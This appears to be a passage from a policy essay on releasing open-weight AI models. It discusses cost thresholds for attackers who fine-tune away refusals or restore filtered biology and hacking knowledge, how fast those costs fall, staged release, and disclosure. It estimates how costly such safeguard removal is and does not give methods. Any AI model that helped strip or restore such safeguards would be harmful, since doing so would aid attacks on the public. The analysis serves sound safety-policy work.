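A $1 million line deals with this problem better. It covers hobbyists, most criminal groups, and a company that would spend $200,000 restoring a model's biology knowledge and then publish the result. The attackers it leaves out are mainly states, the richest of which can train their own models. If a developer has to choose one dollar figure for filtered knowledge, this is the easiest to justify.

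Nobody has shown that a safeguard can meet a release line of $1 million. That budget buys about 46,000 times as much computing as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. A developer would also have to spend about $1 million on each full-scale attempt to break its own model, and one failed attempt would prove little. A small model cannot meet the line at all, because an attacker could train a replacement for less than $1 million.

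A rule that no current model can meet is in effect a ban on releasing any model above φ. It may be worse than an openly stated ban, because a developer could run a weak test and claim to have met the rule. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

### How quickly a dollar line expires

The cost of attacking copies that people have already downloaded keeps falling. If restoration becomes r times cheaper each year, a safeguard that has to stay above an attacker budget B for T years needs a restoration cost today of at least:

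C = B × r^T

Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year. Better training methods have also reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, by roughly threefold a year according to an older Epoch AI estimate. Together, these cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. Including cheaper chips raises this to 8.4-fold. The table shows what each rate would require for three years of protection. The last column shows how long a safeguard that costs $27,000 to defeat today would still cost more than $10,000 to defeat.

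| Yearly fall in cost | Needed today for a $10,000 line | Needed today for a $1 million line | Life of a $27,000 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (chips only) | $27,000 | $2.7 million | 3 years |
| 4.2-fold (chips and threefold efficiency) | $740,000 | $74 million | 8 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' efficiency gain only) | $2.2 million | $216 million | 7 months |
| 8.4-fold (chips and sixfold efficiency) | $5.9 million | $593 million | Under 6 months |

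The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with extra training compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Two of the families gave estimates of fourfold and fivefold gains a year, and the third gave about twentyfold, which the researchers trust less.

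Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. With cheaper chips included, an attack would have to cost between $27,000 and $3.4 billion today to still cost more than $10,000 in three years. The calculation therefore can't reliably predict when a safeguard will fall below the line, but it shows that one just above the line at release may not stay there for long.

Trends in training efficiency may also be a poor guide to restoration. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Someone who downloads a finished model can't redesign it or replace its original training data, so they benefit only from improvements in fine-tuning. The estimate also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, although Ho and colleagues note that progress might be faster for runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^21. The 10,000-step attack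 on the filtered models used only about 10^19 operations.

Cheaper computing makes little difference to the total if most of the money goes to texts and people. In the earlier example, computing accounted for $3,000 of the $20,000 restoration. If computing became 8.4 times cheaper every year and nothing else changed, the restoration would still cost about $17,000 after three years.

Restoration can suddenly become cheaper. Anthropic estimates that experience alone would cut the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals by a factor of almost four. A new attack or a published collection of texts could reduce the cost even more in a single day.

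The retraining ceiling also limits how long any safeguard lasts, and the trends in training efficiency do apply here. If training costs fell 4.2-fold a year, a model that costs $8 million to train today would cost about $108,000 after three years. If they fell 8.4-fold a year, it would cost about $13,500.

Making the model larger might raise the cost of an attack. If the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which was up to $85, rose in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $8,600 for a model with 700 billion. To reach $740,000, it would have to rise with roughly the square of the model's size. There seem to be no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make them easier to restore. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models also need more extensive filtering.

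### A share of the retraining cost

A release line set at 1% or 10% of the cost of training a new model falls as training gets cheaper. If defeating a safeguard gets cheaper at the same rate, a safeguard that takes 10% of the training cost to defeat will stay at 10%.

The 10% test measures restoration cost relative to training cost, but an attacker's budget is a fixed number of dollars. Suppose a model costs $8 million to train and $800,000 to restore. If both costs fell 4.2-fold each year, after three years they would be about $108,000 and $10,800. The model would still pass the test, although a well-funded hobbyist could almost afford to restore it. The rule also sets the lowest bar for the models that are cheapest to train, however dangerous they are.

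The most ambitious version sets the share at 100%, so that the safeguard holds at every budget below the cost of retraining. The developer would then not need to guess its attackers' budgets, because anyone who could afford to restore the model could train one instead. This is a good research goal, and close to the one Rosati defended on LessWrong.

Current methods are a long way from that goal, since nobody knows whether the filtered models would withstand an attack using even 1% of the full retraining cost. The true ceiling may also be well below that cost. Stating the attacker's budget as a share of it is therefore more useful for measuring how good a safeguard is than for deciding whether to release the model.

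### No line at all

The remaining option is to give safeguards no credit. The developer would test a version with its refusals removed and its filtered knowledge put back, and publish the weights only if that version stayed below φ. Assuming that refusals will be removed is realistic. The decision would also hold if restoration became cheaper or a restored copy appeared, though better scaffolds could still make the restored model more dangerous.

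"Everything restored" needs a definition, because with enough training a model can learn things its developer never removed. The natural comparison is the same model trained without the filter. Training that second model could almost double the cost, but a developer could instead train smaller pairs of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and estimate the difference. Moonshot already had an unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike the released model, that version would have extended the frontier of open models on Moonshot's hacking test.

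The rule's main drawback is that it gives developers little reason to filter. If filtering doesn't change the release decision, a developer may skip the expense and publish the unfiltered model whenever it falls below φ. The rule could also prevent the release of a model whose filtering would have kept novices away from dangerous biology for years. It would be very restrictive in 2026, because under OpenAI's thresholds no developer could publish a model as capable as even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

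A developer could reasonably combine this rule with a dollar line by giving no credit for refusals and temporary credit for filtering. The amount of credit for filtering should depend largely on whether anyone would publish a restored copy.

### Expected harm when someone may publish

Suppose a release with no effective safeguard would lead to 0.10 successful attacks a year by hobbyists, 0.05 by criminal groups and 0.01 by states. These invented numbers add up to 0.16 attacks a year, or about one every six years. A $10,000 barrier that stops every hobbyist leaves 0.06 attacks a year. A $3 million barrier that also stops every criminal group leaves 0.01.

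Now let q be the chance that someone publishes a restored copy, which would remove the barrier for everybody. The expected number of attacks a year is:

(1 − q) × attacks with the barrier + q × attacks without it

| Barrier | Nobody publishes | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 | 0.06 | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| $3 million | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.085 |

In this example, the chance of publication matters more than the release line. At a 50% chance of publication, raising the barrier from $10,000 to $3 million reduces the expected number of attacks from 0.11 to 0.085. Keeping the barrier at $10,000 and halving the chance of publication gives the same result, and ruling out publication would reduce the number to 0.06.

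The example is too simple because it treats the barrier and the chance of publication as independent. Fewer parties can afford a $3 million restoration than a $10,000 one. If the higher barrier also reduced the chance of publication from 50% to 10%, the expected number would be 0.025. Much of the benefit of a high barrier may therefore come from reducing the number of possible publishers.

The example also treats every attack as equally harmful. If one attack by a state did as much damage as 20 by hobbyists, states would cause more harm than everyone else combined, and neither barrier would affect that harm. A developer worried about state attacks should ask what the release adds to a state's other options.

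### Buying time for defenses

The best argument for a dollar line is that, although it will expire, a safeguard that holds for a year or two gives defenders time to prepare. The developer can set the line according to how much time defenders need. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week, and Mozilla fixed the extra vulnerability used in Ament and colleagues' most recent attacks soon after they reported it. Hospitals and power companies take much longer to update their systems, and preparing for a new biological threat could take years.

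Other developers' releases also limit how much time a release line can give defenders. If a developer published a frontier-level hacking model with a strong safeguard, attackers might have an equally capable open model without a safeguard six to seven months later, based on the lag that Lee and Barry measured. The safeguard would then have to last only that long. Defeating it would have to cost about $22,000 today to still cost $10,000 after six and a half months if costs fall 4.2-fold a year, and about $32,000 if they fall 8.4-fold. That is far more achievable than three years of protection, but it gives defenders much less time.

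Staged release can also gain time, without relying on tamper resistance. Thinking Machines Lab proposes judging both the model and how prepared defenders are for it. A developer might begin with monitored access through its own servers, then offer hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once defenses improve, so in effect φ can rise over time.

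These stages can also provide evidence about restoration. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial should usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse before publishing the weights. The developer would learn what people try to restore and how far they get while it could still shut down the service. But a careful attacker would wait for the download, so a trial that reveals little misuse is weak evidence about the most capable adversaries.

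Thinking Machines acknowledges that each expansion of access gives more people the chance to misuse the model, and that the stages must move quickly for the lessons from them to stay relevant. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 left time for about two rounds of browser updates but little else. Staging also only postpones the irreversible decision to publish the weights.

### Lambert's objection

All four rules assume that a restored model above φ would do serious damage. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) disputes how much damage recent hacking models have done. On October 6, Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 matched the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's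 weights would have accelerated existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, likewise found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by that date. Blanco adds that this doesn't prove there were none, since an attack may never be traced to a particular model. Investigators of the July attack on Taiwan's government, for example, could not identify the model behind it.

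Lambert's observation is still useful evidence. If GLM-5.3's weights came out on schedule, they had been available for 39 days by October 6. If serious attacks happened at random 50 times a year, the chance of none in that period would be less than 1%. At five a year it would be about 59%, and at the 0.16 a year in the invented example it would be 98%. Assuming that people would notice and trace such attacks, the quiet weeks are strong evidence against predictions of frequent disasters but almost no evidence about rare ones.

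Lambert revisited the argument on October 30, after the wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October". Lambert largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous, and accepted that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs. Lambert also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone with a working Firefox exploit must still get victims to visit a malicious page. Ament and colleagues' results are mixed on this point, because GLM-5.3 broke six Firefox versions but failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. None of their requests triggered a refusal, so there was nothing to restore for this purpose.

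Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but agree that it can also help defenders. So they disagree with Lambert mostly about where to set φ for hacking. If society can absorb the damage from models like GLM-5.3, developers can set φ higher, and restoration cost will matter only for stronger models. The same reasoning is much riskier in biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic and there may be no smaller attacks beforehand to give warning.

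### What a developer would have to disclose

A budget can support a defensible release line for knowledge that is really missing from the weights, provided the line has an expiry date and covers anyone likely to publish a restored copy. It can't do so for refusals. Even where a line makes sense, outsiders can check it only if the developer states all of its assumptions. An invented disclosure for a filtered biology model might look like this:

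| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A biology company restores the model and publishes it; a novice downloads the copy |
| Harm | Meaningful help in making a known biological agent, with the tests used and the score that counts as φ |
| Compute | 100,000 chip-hours, or $300,000 at $3 an hour, including failed runs |
| Data | All the text the filter removed, plus 500 examples written by specialists |
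| Expertise | Four machine-learning engineers and two virologists for three months |
| Expiry date | 18 months after release, assuming that computing costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
| Sharing | A 20% chance that someone publishes a restored copy within those 18 months |

The expiry date affects how much the developer must spend on testing. If the price of computing falls 4.2-fold a year, it falls about 8.6-fold over 18 months. A safeguard meant to withstand $300,000 of computing at the end of that period would need to be tested against about $2.6 million of computing at today's prices.

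OpenAI's account of gpt-oss omits the amount of data, an expiry date, and an estimate of how likely someone is to publish a restored copy. A developer should also give compute in chip-hours or operations, not only in dollars, so that others can update the price later.

With an expiry date, defenders know how long they have, although the weights can't be recalled. The developer could also commit to repeating the attack every six months with the latest methods and publishing the new restoration cost. If the cost fell faster than expected, defenders would get an early warning, and the developer could consider the result before releasing its next model.

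Publishing a restoration cost carries some risk because attackers learn how much money they need. Developers can limit this risk by reporting an attack's cost and result while keeping the method and training texts private. Outside evaluators could check the details under a confidentiality agreement, as METR did for gpt-oss, preferably without giving the developer control over what the evaluators publish.
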